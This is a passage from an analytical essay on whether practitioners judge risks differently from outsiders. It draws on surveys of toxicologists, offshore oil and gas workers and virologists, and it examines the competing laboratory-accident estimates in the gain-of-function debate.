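Experience with animal tests does not seem to make toxicologists doubt them either. British toxicologists who had done experimental work for longer, or who often worked with animals, were slightly more likely to find strong evidence of cancer in the four sample studies (correlations of 0.19 and 0.16). Someone can see clear evidence of cancer in a rat and still doubt that it applies to people, but those who saw strong evidence also tended to trust such tests as a guide to human cancer. Knowledge of the tests therefore probably does not explain why industry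 toxicologists doubted positive results, though knowledge of exposures may explain some of their lower risk ratings.

Job choice and hiring could explain a good deal more. A conservative young scientist who thinks that the public worries too much about chemicals may well prefer a job in industry, and a company may prefer to hire that scientist. The political differences in Lynn's interviews suggest this, because a job in a company's medical department probably would not by itself turn a Carter voter into a Reagan voter. The job could still have made a moderate a little more conservative over the years. Lynn could have tested this explanation by comparing industry and government scientists who had voted the same way, but her comparison of votes and beliefs about thresholds included only 75 respondents, too few for a reliable answer.

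Older university scientists, who did not work for chemical companies, were also more likely than younger ones to believe in thresholds. Lynn suggested that they had entered the field in the 1930s and 1940s, when exposures were very high and action was clearly needed, and may have thought the rules of the 1970s overprotective. If so, a scientist's views on small doses can come from early training and last for decades.

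University toxicologists have interests too, because harmful chemicals are easier to publish about, and probably easier to get grants to study, than harmless ones. Their answers are a useful comparison because their incentives differ from industry's, but not a neutral standard.

None of the surveys followed toxicologists from one employer to another, so they can't show whether toxicologists' views changed after they moved. More recent work has turned to other questions. *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century* (Bearth, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared how the German-speaking Swiss public and European risk assessors view tests that use cells or computer models instead of live animals. It found that some assessors may hesitate to use these tests because they consider them more uncertain. A company that wants to avoid positive animal results might welcome such tests, so comparing answers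 to the same questions by employer would be a new way to check whether employers' interests influence toxicologists' views.

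## Offshore oil workers and managers: familiarity, habituation and control

If long familiarity with a danger makes people underrate it, the effect should appear among offshore oil and gas workers. They spend weeks at a time on platforms that handle oil and gas under high pressure, and most of them never see a major accident. Surveys of toxicologists provide little evidence on this, because most toxicologists do not live with the chemicals they judge.

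On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large production platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. According to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), rules that took effect in 1993 turned some of the public inquiry's main recommendations into law. They require operators to prepare a "safety case", a document explaining how they will control major hazards. Workers who answered the surveys of the 1990s had this disaster in recent memory.

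### Managers who thought the risks controllable

Wright, Pearman and Yardley (2000), in *Risk Perception in the U.K. Oil and Gas Production Industry*, studied loss-prevention managers, whose job is to prevent accidents and limit the damage they do. These managers, and a comparison group of students and managers without this expertise, read short sketches of seven hazardous events in the industry and judged the risks. Overall, the loss-prevention managers rated the events no less risky than the comparison group did, but they believed more strongly that the risks were controllable, were precisely known and posed little threat to future generations.

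Perceived control should have lowered the managers' ratings, but apparently it did not. It may have lowered them while the managers' knowledge of what a gas explosion does to a platform raised them again. A statistical analysis of the factors behind the ratings was inconclusive. The sketches may also have limited the effect of perceived control, because when a sketch describes an event that has already happened, people judge how bad it is rather than how likely it is.

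Wright, Pearman and Yardley suspected that earlier studies had exaggerated the gap between experts' and the public's risk judgements by asking about extreme hazards of great public concern. On this view, a large gap over nuclear power comes mostly from the public's fear of it, and there should be little or no gap over an industry that frightens people less.

However, loss-prevention managers have the job of looking for hazards, so they may see more risk than the managers who set production targets. The comparison group was also not representative of the public, who might have rated the events higher.

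### What platform workers worry about

Surveys of platform workers mostly concern personal risk, so they cannot measure a practitioner gap. They do show which hazards worry people who are exposed to all of them.

Flin and colleagues (1996), in *Risk perception and safety in the UK offshore oil and gas industry*, surveyed 622 workers on six British production platforms. Eighty per cent considered themselves basically safe. Attwood's thesis on offshore accidents lists the share who felt unsafe about each hazard.

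| Hazard to the individual | Felt unsafe | Hazard to the platform or helicopter | Felt unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping | 14% | Vessel hitting the platform | 11% |
| Weather conditions | 13% | Sabotage | 8% |
| Falling object | 11% | Helicopter crash | 8% |
| Food poisoning | 5% | Explosion | 7% |
| Machinery (crushing) | 4% | Toxic gas leak | 7% |
| Electric shock | 4% | Blow-out (uncontrolled flow from a well) | 6% |
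| Fall to a lower level | 4% | Fire | 6% |
| Medical problems | 3% | Structural failure | 4% |

More workers felt unsafe about slipping than about an explosion, although an explosion could kill everyone on board. This makes sense if they were thinking about what was likely to happen to them. Attwood also gives a count of accidents on British drilling rigs in 1997 and 1998, in which trips and slips came second to injuries from lifting and carrying.

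For the major hazards, the workers' relative feelings of safety agreed with the engineers' risk calculations. But operators had recently done such calculations for their safety cases and had presumably explained them to staff, so the agreement may show only that the workers had accepted the official figures, as with the Oregon experts and nuclear power.

Flin and colleagues found that management's commitment to safety, along with attitudes to safety on the platform, had the greatest direct effect on how much risk offshore workers perceived. Staff at the Finnish nuclear plant also judged danger largely by what they thought of top management. But offshore workers did not fully trust their companies. At least 60 per cent agreed that good safety proposals often fail because they cost too much.

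*Risk perception and safety in Norwegian offshore workers* (Rundmo, 1996) reports a matching study, with replies from 915 people in 1990 and 1,138 in 1994. Significantly fewer felt at risk in 1994, as habituation would produce. But more of them were also satisfied with safety measures, and according to Attwood they had more say over their own work and suffered less from cold, noise and vibration. Memories of Piper Alpha had also had four more years to fade. Any of these changes could explain why fewer people felt at risk.

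Perceived risk also correlated positively with accidents in the Norwegian data. Having an accident may make people more worried, or some jobs may be more dangerous and the people who do them know it. Rundmo thought that trying to improve safety by changing how much risk workers perceive was pointless, and recommended changing the conditions that affect both their perceptions and their safety.

Perceived risk seems to depend on the platform as well as the country. Angelopoulos (2004), in *Safety attitudes of offshore petroleum personnel in the UK and Norway*, re-analysed the 1,138 Norwegian and 622 British answers. Attitudes to safety differed clearly by country, but on perceived risk several platforms resembled platforms in the other country more than those in their own. Platforms in the same country share an industry, a sea and a set of national rules, so something about the individual platform,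 such as its age, its managers or its accident history, must also affect the ratings.

Perceptions of risk also vary by job. In the 2025 survey by Havtil, Norway's safety regulator, more than 40 per cent of offshore workers believed that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. The belief was strongest among people in process work, maintenance and construction, who handle the equipment. Their worry had some basis, since the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations had nearly doubled in a year. Years of working with ageing equipment had apparently not stopped them from noticing its condition.

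### Why quiet years teach so little about disasters

Habituation could work as follows. A new worker arrives on a gas platform with some idea of the danger and usually some fear. Each shift without an accident is weak evidence that the platform is safe, because such shifts are slightly more common on safe platforms. The fear also fades as noises that seemed threatening turn out to be routine. When the worker skips a check to save ten minutes and nothing happens, the check seems less necessary. After some years the worker is calm, and new recruits learn how worried to be from colleagues like this.

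The weak step is the inference from quiet shifts to safety. Suppose that a disaster happens once in 1,000 plant-years, or once a year among 1,000 similar plants. The chance that a worker sees nothing in 20 years at one plant is

(1 − 1/1,000)^20 = 0.999^20 ≈ 0.98.

At a plant that averages one disaster in 1,000 years, about 98 per cent of workers would finish a 20-year career without seeing one. If the plant were ten times as dangerous, with one disaster in 100 years, about 82 per cent still would (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

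Suppose that a worker starts out thinking it equally likely that the plant is the safer or the more dangerous kind. After 20 quiet years, the probability that it is the safer kind should rise from 50 per cent to

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.82) ≈ 54 per cent.

The worker's estimate of the yearly risk should fall by only 7 per cent, from 0.55 per cent to about 0.51 per cent. The worker would need about 325 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent sure of being at the safer kind of plant. An industry with 100 such plants would gain that much experience in little more than three years, provided the plants were alike. Workers can therefore learn far more about disasters from the industry's records than from their own careers.

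Personal experience is much more informative about common injuries. If one way of working injures someone in half of all years and another does so in one year out of 20, then five years without an injury raise the probability that a worker is using the safer method from 50 to 96 per cent. Experience should therefore change a worker's estimate of the risk from ladders a good deal, but their estimate of the risk from blow-outs hardly at all.

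People seem to give too little weight to rare bad outcomes when they learn the odds from experience. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had students choose between a sure 3 points and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. When the students read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble. When they had to discover the odds by trying each option as often as they liked, 88 per cent did. They tended to try each option only a few times, so many of them seldom or never saw the bad outcome. Workers learn about disasters mainly from their own experience, which rarely includes one, while the public learns mainly from news reports of those that happen. This would lead workers to judge the risk of rare disasters lower than the public does, even if both groups were equally intelligent and honest. The experiment is only a loose guide, though,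 because a 20 per cent chance of winning nothing is very different from a one in a thousand chance of an explosion.

Surveys of current staff also miss most of the workers who had bad experiences, because those who were on a platform when it exploded may have died or left the industry.

The offshore surveys give little direct evidence that workers become habituated to risk. In the British survey, at least 60 per cent rejected the statement that they never thought about the risks now that they were used to the work. Some British offshore workers have told interviewers that they mentally rehearse worst cases, including helicopter crashes. The survey answer is limited evidence against habituation, however, because workers may have been reluctant to admit carelessness in a survey that HSE and six oil and gas companies paid for. Workers who had stopped noticing a danger would also have had trouble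 reporting it.

Researchers often ask workers how safe they *feel* or how often they are afraid. Fear can fade while a worker's estimate of the risk stays the same, so an experienced driller may rarely feel afraid and still accurately estimate the chance of a blow-out. In that case, surveys of feelings would exaggerate the effect of familiarity on risk judgments.

### Near misses that look like successes

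A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It should be valuable feedback for people who rarely see disasters. But someone who looks only at the outcome will count it as one more day without an accident.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) ran experiments with students and with NASA staff and contractors. Participants read about a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third the craft survived a fault only because it happened to be facing the right way. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous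 storm.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect of a near miss on later risk-taking depends on how people interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur went on to take more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost occurred took more precautions. This pattern appeared for both hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

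At least 60 per cent of the British sample of offshore workers agreed that many minor accidents are a sign that more serious ones could follow. This view is prudent, but it can also mislead, because a platform with few slips may still have corroded gas pipes.

People also have to hear about near misses to learn from them. Workers quoted in Always Safe's *Observation of Hazards* (2022) said that reporting a hazard could anger colleagues, harm the rig's reputation or lead to so many interviews that it became a personal strain. If hazards go unreported, most of the workforce will think the platform has fewer of them than it does.

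Practitioners can be critical of how their own industry handles risk. Norway's regulator once questioned 231 platform chiefs, operations leaders, technical staff and worker representatives about risk analysis. News in English's *Survey reveals offshore risk* reports that they described a lack of it, and that some admitted starting operations without measures to reduce the risk. A gas leak on the Gullfaks C platform, one of the most serious recent incidents at the time, could have led to a blow-out. The regulator, Havtil (2026), counted 32 near misses with the potential for a major accident in Norwegian waters in 2025, excluding those involving helicopters. Nobody died in an accident on an installation there that year. A worker who knew only about the deaths would think the industry safer than one who also knew about the near misses.

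### Control and confidence in one's own skill

Rundmo found that workers' emotional reactions to a hazard depended on how controllable they thought it was. *Risk Perception by Offshore Oil Personnel During Bad Weather Conditions* (Rundmo and Sjöberg, 1998), a survey of 179 people on a Norwegian platform that moved in heavy seas, suggests the same. A minority worried about the movements, but more people worried about how the platform was built. Workers feel the movements in every storm and can hold on, but they cannot change the construction. They may also simply have reasoned that movement is harmless if the structure is sound.

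Training may give people a justified belief in their control or make them overconfident. Gregersen (1996), in *Young Drivers' Overestimation of Their Own Skill*, randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups for about half an hour on a slippery track. One group practised braking and swerving to avoid an obstacle. The other did exercises meant to show them that their skill might not be enough. When Gregersen tested them a week later, the groups drove equally well, but those who had practised the manoeuvres rated their skill higher. Safety training that leaves people feeling competent could therefore lower their risk ratings without lowering their risk. However, learner drivers with half an hour's practice are a poor model for a driller with 15 years' experience.

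Experience seems to protect offshore workers from ordinary injuries. On British drilling rigs, Attwood's figures show 80 injuries per 1,000 employees under 21 and 8 per 1,000 employees aged 41 to 50. An older worker who thinks he is less likely than a new recruit to get hurt is probably right, although some older workers also have safer jobs. However, people with seven to ten years' experience appeared more likely to have accidents than some less experienced colleagues, perhaps because they were overconfident or had moved to more dangerous tasks.

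A careful worker can avoid trapping a hand in a winch, but skill gives much less protection against a disaster that somebody else causes, such as a ruptured gas pipe on the deck below. Most British offshore workers agreed that human failure causes most accidents and rejected the idea that accidents just happen. Someone who believes this may feel safe because they are careful, or unsafe because their colleagues are careless.

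Perceived control appears to affect fear more reliably than it affects risk ratings. Rundmo found that emotional reactions changed with perceived control, while Wright, Pearman and Yardley found that managers who felt more in control did not rate overall riskiness any lower.

### Accidents and information that raise concern

Offshore workers still react to accidents despite their familiarity with the hazards. Every other year, the Norwegian regulator asks them how often they are afraid of each of 14 kinds of accident. In 2025, 6,349 people replied. Between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, fear of ten kinds of accident fell significantly, and only fear of a helicopter accident rose. In February 2024, a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter had ditched in the sea near Bergen, killing one person and injuring five.

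Workers had flown to platforms by helicopter throughout their careers, almost always without incident, yet a single crash was apparently enough to raise their fear. A general rise in anxiety cannot explain the change, because fear of most other accidents fell at the same time. The workers were also passengers with no control over the aircraft, and the crash was recent and close to home.

Such reactions can last for years. JPT's *Survey of Oil and Gas Workers Reveals Helicopter Safety Fears* reports a trade union survey after the same crash, in which 75 per cent of offshore members said they would never again fly in another model, the Super Puma H225. An H225 had crashed off Norway in 2016, killing all 13 people on board. Members who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower.

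The most feared hazards in the Norwegian survey were again ordinary ones. In 2025, 43.8 per cent of respondents were afraid of dropped objects at least several times every six months, and 30.1 per cent feared a serious work accident as often. Dropped objects are a familiar hazard on any platform with cranes, and workers see or hear of them regularly, which reminds them of the danger instead of reassuring them that they are safe.

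Workers also revise their judgments when they receive new information. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, asked workers at chemical plants to rate the accident risk of their jobs. Each worker then saw a warning label for a chemical that would supposedly replace the ones they used, and rated the job again. The average rating roughly tripled among workers shown a label for asbestos or the explosive TNT, and nearly doubled for a chemical used in tear gas. It fell by about half for baking soda. The increases suggest that workers were able and willing to see their jobs as dangerous.

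Workers' beliefs about the risk of their jobs are also closely related to their industry's accident rate in general, according to an article on workplace regulation published by the Cato Institute. But the label experiment concerned substances that were new to the workers' jobs, so it does not show that someone who has handled a solvent for 20 years would react as strongly to a new warning about it. Habituation could persist in that case, because the worker can weigh 20 years of apparently harmless experience against the label.

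### Choosing to believe that a job is safe

Fear is unpleasant, which gives people in dangerous jobs a reason to stop believing in the danger. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled this idea in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one is doing. In the model, people take a dangerous job knowing its true risk. They can then partly choose what to believe, for example by paying attention only to reassuring information, and the belief persists. Later, safety equipment becomes available.

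In an invented example, an accident would cost a worker $20,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $200 a year. Equipment that prevents it costs $120 a year, so it is worth buying. A worker who fully believes in the risk also suffers fear as bad as losing $600 a year, and one who half believes in it suffers half as much fear. The equipment removes both the danger and the fear.

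To buy the equipment when it arrives, the worker has to believe in at least 15 per cent of the true risk, because

0.15 × ($200 + $600) = $120.

A worker who stays worried enough to buy the equipment suffers fear equivalent to losing 0.15 × $600 = $90 in the year before it arrives. A worker who believes that the job is perfectly safe feels no fear but won't buy the equipment, and so loses $200 − $120 = $80 the following year. Believing that the job is safe therefore leaves the worker $10 better off. If full fear were only as bad as losing $300, the worker would do better to stay worried enough to buy the equipment. In this model, workers are most likely to deny the danger in the jobs that would frighten them most if they faced the facts.

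In the model, a law requiring everyone to use the equipment would leave the worker in the first example better off, because the worker would pay $120 to avoid an expected loss of $200 and would still feel no fear. But workers who believe they are safe will see no need for such a law.

Denial of this kind and habituation both leave experienced staff less worried than newcomers, but denial should start soon after workers take the job, when fear is worst, whereas habituation should take years. The Norwegian and British surveys did not follow individual workers from their first day, so they cannot show which happens.

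Some evidence supports the idea that fear makes workers worse off. *Using the Job Demands–Resources model to investigate risk perception* found that, among 986 Norwegian offshore workers, those who perceived more risk were less satisfied with their jobs. But a large share of workers thought that poor maintenance had made their platforms less safe. This is hard to reconcile with the model of denial, because they kept an unpleasant belief about a danger they could not remove on their own. Denial may be more common where nobody has recently pointed out the problem, or for disasters so rare that a false belief is unlikely to be exposed.

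### What familiarity predicts

Familiarity alone does not predict whether practitioners will see less risk than other people. Offshore workers do not worry least about slips and dropped objects, the hazards they encounter most often, and the loss-prevention managers did not give lower ratings than people who had never managed risks on a platform.

The effect of familiarity depends on how often the hazard causes visible harm. When harm is frequent, familiarity can make practitioners more worried than the public, as it apparently did for the Swedish taxi drivers who rated their risk of a traffic accident well above the national average. When harm is rare and severe, practitioners experience almost nothing but days without accidents, and they are likely to become calmer than those days justify. The comparison also depends on how worried the public already is. People onshore probably give little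 thought to dropped objects, so practitioners may easily rate that risk higher. But if a technology already frightens the public, practitioners will give lower ratings even if experience has taught them nothing.

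## Virologists and gain-of-function research

Nobody has used a large survey to ask virologists, other scientists and the public the same question about the danger of gain-of-function experiments, so it is unknown how much virologists' judgments differ from those of the other groups. The evidence is indirect and comes from two rival petitions, a survey about the origin of COVID-19, two published risk estimates and many public statements.

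Most of the evidence concerns virologists in general, few of whom do the disputed experiments. According to *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014), only about 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, possibly met the definition when the US government stopped funding such work in October 2014. Strictly, most virologists are outside experts on gain-of-function research. But they work in similar laboratories, apply to the same funders and would feel the effects of stricter rules, so they are closer to being practitioners than epidemiologists are.

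### Two petitions

The dispute began in 2011, when two research groups modified the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between mammals. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that someone might misuse the research. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work in January 2012 and resumed it in 2013, after the authorities tightened safety rules. Accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then revived the argument. In July 2014 a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a longer halt and more discussion. A few weeks later a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the experiments were valuable and the existing rules sufficient. Hundreds of scientists signed one petition or the other.

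Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, matched 378 signers with 19,257 of their papers. They used the papers to identify who had collaborated with whom before the dispute and to sort the signers' research into eight specialties. They tested how well collaborators and specialties predicted which petition a person signed, controlling for sex, country, academic degree and number of publications.

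Scientists who worked mainly on virology or immunology tended to sign in support of the existing safeguards, as did those in cellular biochemistry to a lesser degree. Signers who wanted a halt came from a wider range of fields, including public health, evolutionary genetics, the social side of health care, and HIV vaccines and drugs. The HIV specialists also work on a deadly virus, so working with dangerous pathogens evidently did not lead everyone to the same side.

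A petition shows which policy a person will support in public, but perceived risk is only one reason for that choice. Two scientists might agree that a laboratory has a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic and still sign different petitions because one expects the experiments to lead to better vaccines. A third might think the risk is tiny but want the experiments halted because nobody consulted the public. Petitions also leave out people who have no firm view or dislike signing them. The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that, among scientists who took a public side, virologists and immunologists were more willing than others to accept whatever risk they saw.

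Edelmann and colleagues suggest that these specialists know the laboratory safety procedures better and trust them more, but they measured neither knowledge nor trust. Familiarity could produce the same pattern, and so could self-selection, since people who worry about handling viruses may not become virologists. The researchers also argue that most signers had no direct financial interest in the experiments, which is plausible given how few projects there were. But a virologist who has never worked on flu may still fear that restrictions will spread to the rest of the field.

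Among opponents of the research, the number of past collaborators who had signed the same petition strongly predicted a person's position, and specialty hardly mattered once the analysis included collaborators. Among supporters, the influence of collaborators shrank when the analysis included specialty. This could mean that supporters relied on their expertise, while opponents relied on their collaborators.

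The contrast is probably less sharp than that. Virologists mostly collaborate with other virologists, so if they persuade one another until the whole field agrees, the agreement will appear in a statistical model as an effect of field. Opponents were scattered over many fields where most scientists had not signed anything, so personal contacts were the obvious explanation when a particular epidemiologist did. Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge that data from a single point in time cannot prove that collaborators influenced anyone.

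### The origin of COVID-19 and of the next pandemic

The best direct comparison of virologists with other experts concerns a related question, whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a research accident. For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues invited 1,138 experts to answer anonymously and received usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. These were 78 epidemiologists, 74 virologists, and 16 specialists in biosafety, biosecurity or evolutionary genetics. The researchers excluded countries that the campaign group Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia, because scientists there might fear reprisals.

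On average, the experts gave a natural origin a probability of 77 per cent and a research accident 21 per cent. About one in five gave a non-natural origin a probability of at least 50 per cent. People from outside the field gave similar answers. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024), 10 of 54 forecasters with strong track records thought a research accident was the most likely cause.

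Virologists and epidemiologists did not differ significantly on where COVID-19 came from. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The report's chart appears to put the average probability of a natural origin at 82 per cent among virologists and 72 per cent among epidemiologists. Judging by the published spread of answers, the standard deviation was about 26 points, so the smallest difference that a simple test would call significant is

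1.96 × 26 × √(1/78 + 1/74) ≈ 8 points.

If the chart's figures are group averages, the difference was borderline, and whether it is significant may depend on the test.

The two groups differed more clearly about the next pandemic. Ninety-six per cent of virologists expected it to have a natural origin, compared with 85 per cent of epidemiologists. About 3 virologists and 12 epidemiologists expected something else. Medical Brief, a South African news service, reports that virologists put the chance of a laboratory accident causing the next pandemic at 8 per cent on average, and epidemiologists at 21 per cent.

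That 13-point difference is the closest thing to a practitioner gap in this field, and it is in the expected direction. The gap may be easier to see over the next pandemic than over the last one because the large body of published evidence about COVID-19 limits how far opinions can diverge, while a forecast depends more on how safe one thinks laboratories are. Virologists may know that laboratories are safe, or may not want to think otherwise. But the question covered accidents in any biomedical research, including work on unaltered natural viruses, so it does not isolate gain-of-function experiments.

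Critics questioned the sample and the expertise of its members. Only 15 per cent of those invited took part. The researchers also let invited experts recommend others, and virologists may have recommended epidemiologists who think as they do, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The questionnaire also asked the experts which of several studies they knew, and a third said they were familiar with one that did not exist. Only 22 per cent knew of a much-discussed 2018 proposal for coronavirus research that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology and that the US defence research agency had rejected. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has criticised such research for years, observed that 11 per cent knew none of the listed studies and answered anyway. He also thought it odd to hold a strong opinion on the origin while believing, as half the respondents did, that major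 gaps remained in the research.

Seth Baum, one of the researchers, replied that people can have expertise without having read every study, and that familiarity with the studies did not correlate significantly with opinions on the origin. His reply answers the criticism that ignorance produced the result, but not the concern about who chose to take part.

The experts mostly wanted more safety measures, whatever they thought of the odds. Of the 116 who made specific suggestions for governing future pandemics, an average of 94 per cent across six questions proposed tougher measures. In a final open question, 18 experts asked for stricter controls on work with dangerous pathogens, while 10 warned against rules that would stifle research. As with the Colorado and New Mexico scientists' views on radioactive waste, a low estimate of the danger went with a wish to reduce it further.

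### What the public makes of the research

In *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (2020), MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues surveyed 552 adults in Australia and the United States in 2017. The survey covered "dual-use" research, which could do either good or harm, and its examples included altered flu viruses. Respondents answered questions about the risks of this research, read background information and case studies, and then answered the questions again.

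| Opinion | Before the information | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a laboratory accident is high or very high | 29% | 42% |
| Risk of bioterrorism is high or very high | 34% | 44% |
| Engineering flu viruses is unacceptable | 28% | 44% |
| Not confident that laboratories store engineered viruses securely | 35% | 52% |

Only 23 per cent of respondents had known about gain-of-function research beforehand. Two-thirds did not change their minds about whether it was acceptable. Among those who began unsure, 37 per cent came to oppose it and 10 per cent to support it.

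Surveys about radiation and nuclear power have usually found that better-informed people see somewhat less risk, but in this survey information made people more worried. The kind of information presumably matters more than the amount. A course on laboratory safety would describe sealed cabinets and protective clothing, while an account of current biosecurity problems describes accidents and possible misuse. MacIntyre and colleagues called their material factual and non-partisan, but conceded that the survey's framing might have biased the answers. Asking people the same question before and after a warning may also suggest that they ought to change their answer.

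These results make a practitioner gap hard to define for gain-of-function research. Most people had not heard of the research, whereas most already have an opinion on nuclear power before they are surveyed. The size of any gap would therefore depend heavily on what pollsters told people just before asking for their views.

The researchers excluded from the survey 52 people who worked in medical research, infectious disease research or law enforcement, because their jobs might have biased them. This was sensible in a study of public opinion, but including them might have given a hint of the gap. MacIntyre and colleagues recommended separate surveys of researchers, policy makers and security staff.

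### Two estimates of the same danger

Two calculations published in the same journal within six weeks of each other show how differently an epidemiologist and a practitioner can judge the chance of an accident. One was by Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a centre for health security. The other was by Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two groups whose experiments had started the dispute.

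Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads widely. American records for 2004 to 2010 showed 4 infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Estimates of the chance that a readily transmissible flu virus would then escape control ranged from about 5 to 60 per cent. The product is

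0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 per laboratory-year

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or roughly one in 1,000.

They also estimated a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. They applied the infection rates of past flu pandemics, 24 to 38 per cent, to a world population of about 7 billion, and considered fatality rates from 1 to 60 per cent. The 2 million figure looks like a slip, because 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 is about 17 million. Their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year fits 17 million, not 2 million.

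Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, concluded that an infection at his own laboratory in Rotterdam would spread to others "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell, who points out that Fouchier started from the same data. Fouchier lowered his estimate of the risk in eight steps. He calculated the risk per person and then allowed for the ten people with access to his laboratory, so the table converts his figures to laboratory-years.

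| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 4 |
| People with access per laboratory | About 34 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Extra precautions | Not counted | × 0.1 | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | Not counted | × 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Not counted | × 0.2 | 5 |
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
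| Chance of wide spread, before reductions | 5–60% | 5–60% | 1 |
| Infected staff give off less virus | Not counted | × 0.01 | 100 |
| Quarantine | Not counted | × 0.01 | 100 |
| Virus spreads less well in people | Not counted | × 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000 on the chance that anyone becomes infected and by another factor of 20,000 on the chance that the infection spreads. Some of Fouchier's reductions are modest and supported by evidence. He counted fewer than one infection because none of the recorded infections involved a virus. His factor of 0.35 for vaccination comes from trials in which flu vaccines were about 65 per cent effective. He thought that 65 per cent probably understated his staff's protection, because they had strong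 antibody levels.

The round factors of 10 for extra precautions and 100 for each of two other steps together account for a ratio of 100,000. Fouchier wrote that nobody had an exact figure for the effect of individual safety measures, and that he assumed at least a factor of 10. For quarantine, he reasoned that an exposed worker at home would meet one other person or nobody, instead of the hundred or so people an adult normally meets in five days. His argument about contacts is reasonable if the worker goes into quarantine before infecting anyone.

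### The replies

Lipsitch and Inglesby had said that their figures might be too high, for several reasons that Fouchier then developed. Most such work takes place in laboratories with more protection than the ones in the records, and a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. They had also given reasons why the figures might be too low. For example, other countries may have weaker standards, and the four infections occurred in high-containment laboratories, while the 2,044 laboratory-years include some laboratories outside that category.

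Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, accepted that a risk assessment should give some credit for extra safeguards, but called the factor of 10 "arbitrary". They had a stronger objection to the starting figure. When something has not happened in a given number of trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by that number. No virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of

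3 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 0.15 per cent,

which is not much below the original 0.2 per cent. The records cannot show that viruses are safer to work with than bacteria.

Viruses have also infected laboratory staff elsewhere. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) lists more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including outbreaks of the original SARS virus linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. These outbreaks did not come from gain-of-function experiments, but the virus could spread between people.

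In their reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby also accused Fouchier of counting the same protection twice. Many of the workers in the infection records had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the recorded infection rate already reflected those benefits. If a vaccinated and treated worker was infected anyway, they thought the worker's infectiousness was more likely to be reduced by a factor of 5 to 8 than by a factor of 100.

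Fouchier's remaining safeguards depend on somebody noticing the infection. If nobody does, the worker gets neither drugs nor quarantine, so multiplying the reductions as if they were independent exaggerates their combined effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one infection in ten goes unnoticed and that the other nine carry no risk at all. Even with Fouchier's halving for a virus that spreads less well in people, and ignoring whatever vaccination does to infectiousness, the chance of wide spread is

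0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025 at the low end

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03 at the high end,

a thousand times Fouchier's figures. Three accidents that the CDC had recently reported illustrate the problem. In each, staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed that it was harmless. Vaccinating and monitoring the staff of the original laboratory would not have protected the people who received it.

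*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 laboratory infections in the American records for 2004 to 2010 killed anyone or spread to another person. None of the 11 was viral, so they are a poor guide to what would happen after a laboratory infection with flu.

The two sides also disagreed about what the altered viruses would do in people. Fouchier argued that the viruses had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well among humans and kill far fewer than 60 per cent of those infected. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that he had earlier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They added that the experiments were meant to show which natural viruses threatened people, so if results in ferrets are a poor guide to humans, the experiments are less risky but also lose much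 of their benefit. Fouchier disagreed, arguing that researchers have to validate results from any animal before applying them to people, and that the experiments still taught them how viruses travel through the air.

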